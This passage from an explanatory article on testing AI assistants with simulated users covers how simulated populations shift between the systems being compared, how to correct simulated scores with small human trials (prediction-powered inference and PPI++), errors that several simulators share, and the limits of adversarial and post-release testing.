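One example is a test of two health coaches in which the simulator's instructions describe the user only as a 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms, and the other keeps it general. The language model has learned from its training text that athletes are more likely than other people to have technical conversations about exercise, so it may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. A real man's history wouldn't change because of how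 his coach talks.

The invented figures below show how much this could matter. Half of the real users are athletes.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied athletes | 80% | 70% |
| Satisfied non-athletes | 40% | 60% |
| Satisfied real users (half athletes) | 60% | 65% |
| Simulated users who are athletes | 90% | 30% |
| Satisfied simulated users | 76% | 63% |

Real users prefer the general coach by 5 points, but simulated users prefer the technical coach by 13. Each simulated athlete and non-athlete already reacts exactly as a real one would, so making their reactions more realistic would not fix the ranking.

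Lin and colleagues propose a check that requires no human data. After the conversation, the developer asks the simulated user about something the system couldn't have changed, such as their race or whether they had heard of a book beforehand. If the answers differ between the two systems being compared, the simulated populations differ. To measure the difference, the developer takes the gap between the two systems in the share of users giving each answer, adds up the gaps, and halves the total. For the question "Are you an athlete?", the shares answering yes and no each differ by 0.6, so the result is (0.6 + 0.6)/2, or 0.6.

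They tried this in a simulated opinion survey, with a leading statement before each question, and in conversations where an agent described a book or film positively or negatively. The simulated populations shifted substantially with most of the models. With the two smallest and oldest models, they shifted very little in the film test, perhaps because those models are worse at inferring what kind of person would have such a conversation.

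As a partial remedy, the researchers asked the simulated users for more details about themselves and added the answers to the instructions for both tests. General details such as income and education sometimes made the shift larger, while details closely related to the subject of the test usually reduced it. The measured effect of the leading statement or the agent's attitude changed as the first details were added and then levelled off, which suggests that the shift had been distorting the measurement. But the study has no human results, so it can't show how close the final estimates are to the truth.

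*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in simulators trained on past conversations. Developers often label each conversation afterward and train the simulator to follow the label. But the label depends partly on what the agent in that conversation did. For example, if a bad agent annoyed a customer, the label "frustrated" may lead the simulator to play someone just as frustrated with a much better agent. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault of this kind, their simulator ranked the agents less accurately.

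### Correcting a simulated score with a small human trial

A small number of human sessions can correct a large simulated test. Suppose a system succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated sessions. The developer then picks 100 further tasks at random and runs each twice, once with a simulated user and once with a person. The system succeeds with 78 of the simulated users and 66 of the people. The simulated success rate on these tasks was 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

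This method is called prediction-powered inference. One can also write the estimate as 66 + (80 − 78). The human trial gives 66%, and the correction adds 2 points because the 100 tasks were slightly harder for simulated users than the 1,000 were.

The precision depends on how often the two outcomes differ on the same task. A difference of 12 successes could mean that 13 tasks succeeded only with the simulated user and one only with the person, so 14 tasks differ. It could also mean 19 and seven, so 26 differ. If d is the share of tasks that differ, the standard error is

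√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + (d − 0.12²)/100).

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human sessions alone | 66% | 4.7 points |
| Corrected, 14 tasks differ | 68% | 3.8 points |
| Corrected, 26 tasks differ | 68% | 5.1 points |

With 14 differing tasks, the simulated sessions improve the estimate as much as about 58 extra human sessions would. Running a million more of them would lower the standard error only to about 3.5 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. The break-even point is about 22 differing tasks, so with 26 the developer would do better to ignore the simulation.

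*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* gives the general condition.

This 2026 paper shows that the correction helps when the variance of the simulated outcomes is less than twice their covariance with the human outcomes. In the example, the variance is about 0.17, so the correction helps when 14 tasks differ (twice the covariance is about 0.27) but not when 26 do (about 0.15). A simulator with the right average success rate can therefore still be useless for this purpose if it succeeds and fails on the wrong tasks.

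*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) warns that the plain correction can be arbitrarily worse than using the human data alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ, which makes the estimate 66 + λ(80 − 78). A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With 26 differing tasks, the best weight is about 0.4, giving an estimate of 66.8% with a standard error of about 4.4 points. With large samples, the weighted estimate is never less precise than the estimate from the human sessions alone.

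The method doesn't require the simulator to be realistic, but it does make other assumptions:

- The 100 tasks are a random sample of the same kinds of task as the 1,000.
- The people in the trial are representative of the people who will use the system.
- The system, the simulator and the definition of success stay the same throughout.
- The developer hasn't used the 100 human results to train or adjust the simulator.

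Recruiting representative people may be the hardest part. Seshadri and colleagues found that one simulator was almost exactly right on average for one group of Americans but more than 10 points too high for another, so a correction based on either group would be wrong for the other.

A correction for one system may also be wrong for the next. Bodhwani and colleagues reweighted their simulated customers to match human ratings. The rank correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but fell to 0.68 on types of customer they had left out.

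Results from opinion surveys are more encouraging. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each answer in seven of the countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse, so the improvement came from errors that the countries shared.

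### Varied users, attackers and real customers

Most simulated customers are cooperative, so testing with difficult ones can reveal failures that an ordinary test misses. Bodhwani and colleagues created six types of simulated customer that differed in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness. In the shop tasks, the average success rate fell from 47% with the standard simulated customer to 27% with these six types. This shows a developer which types lead to more failures, but the developer can't tell whether 47% or 27% is closer to the real rate without knowing how common each type is among real customers.

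Several simulators can agree on a result and still be wrong, because they can share the same errors. In Zerhoudi's survey, 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six models. About two-thirds of this shared error was also the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement between the models was therefore a better warning of errors in comparisons between countries than of errors in estimates for single countries. Errors can also cancel out when a simulator overrates two assistants equally and their scores are compared.

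Even for comparisons, agreement among the models did not guarantee accuracy. Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Among the rest, 54.8% of those with a clear verdict were still wrong by more than 10 points, down from 63.7%.

Tests with deliberate attackers show whether someone can make the system fail on purpose, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses simulated users with hidden adversarial goals, who plan each message based on the assistant's last reply. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but little can be concluded when an attack fails. For example, new adversaries beat versions of the Go program KataGo that had been trained to resist earlier ones.

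A human trial can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate, such as the silent discomfort in the interviewing study. It can also confirm a gain first seen with stand-ins, as Leela's developers did by testing their odds-chess upgrade on bots and then on people. But a small trial can easily miss rare failures. If a failure never occurs in 100 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.3% if it never occurs in 1,000.

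Monitoring after release can provide far more sessions than a trial, with people who have their own reasons for using the system. It can also show whether people change their behaviour as they get used to the system. But it comes too late to protect the first people affected, and conversation records won't show that a user was uncomfortable if the user never said so. Brief surveys can fill part of this gap, although people who have stopped using the system are unlikely to answer them.

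Some automatic signals are easy enough to check after every change. Bodhwani and colleagues found that recording whether a conversation ended normally caught every case where the agent was cut off partway through. These cases made up only 3.5% of all failures, so an agent could pass this check and still fail most of its customers. The researchers recommend repeating the full comparison whenever the judge, the simulator or the range of candidate systems changes, or when the leading candidates are nearly equal.
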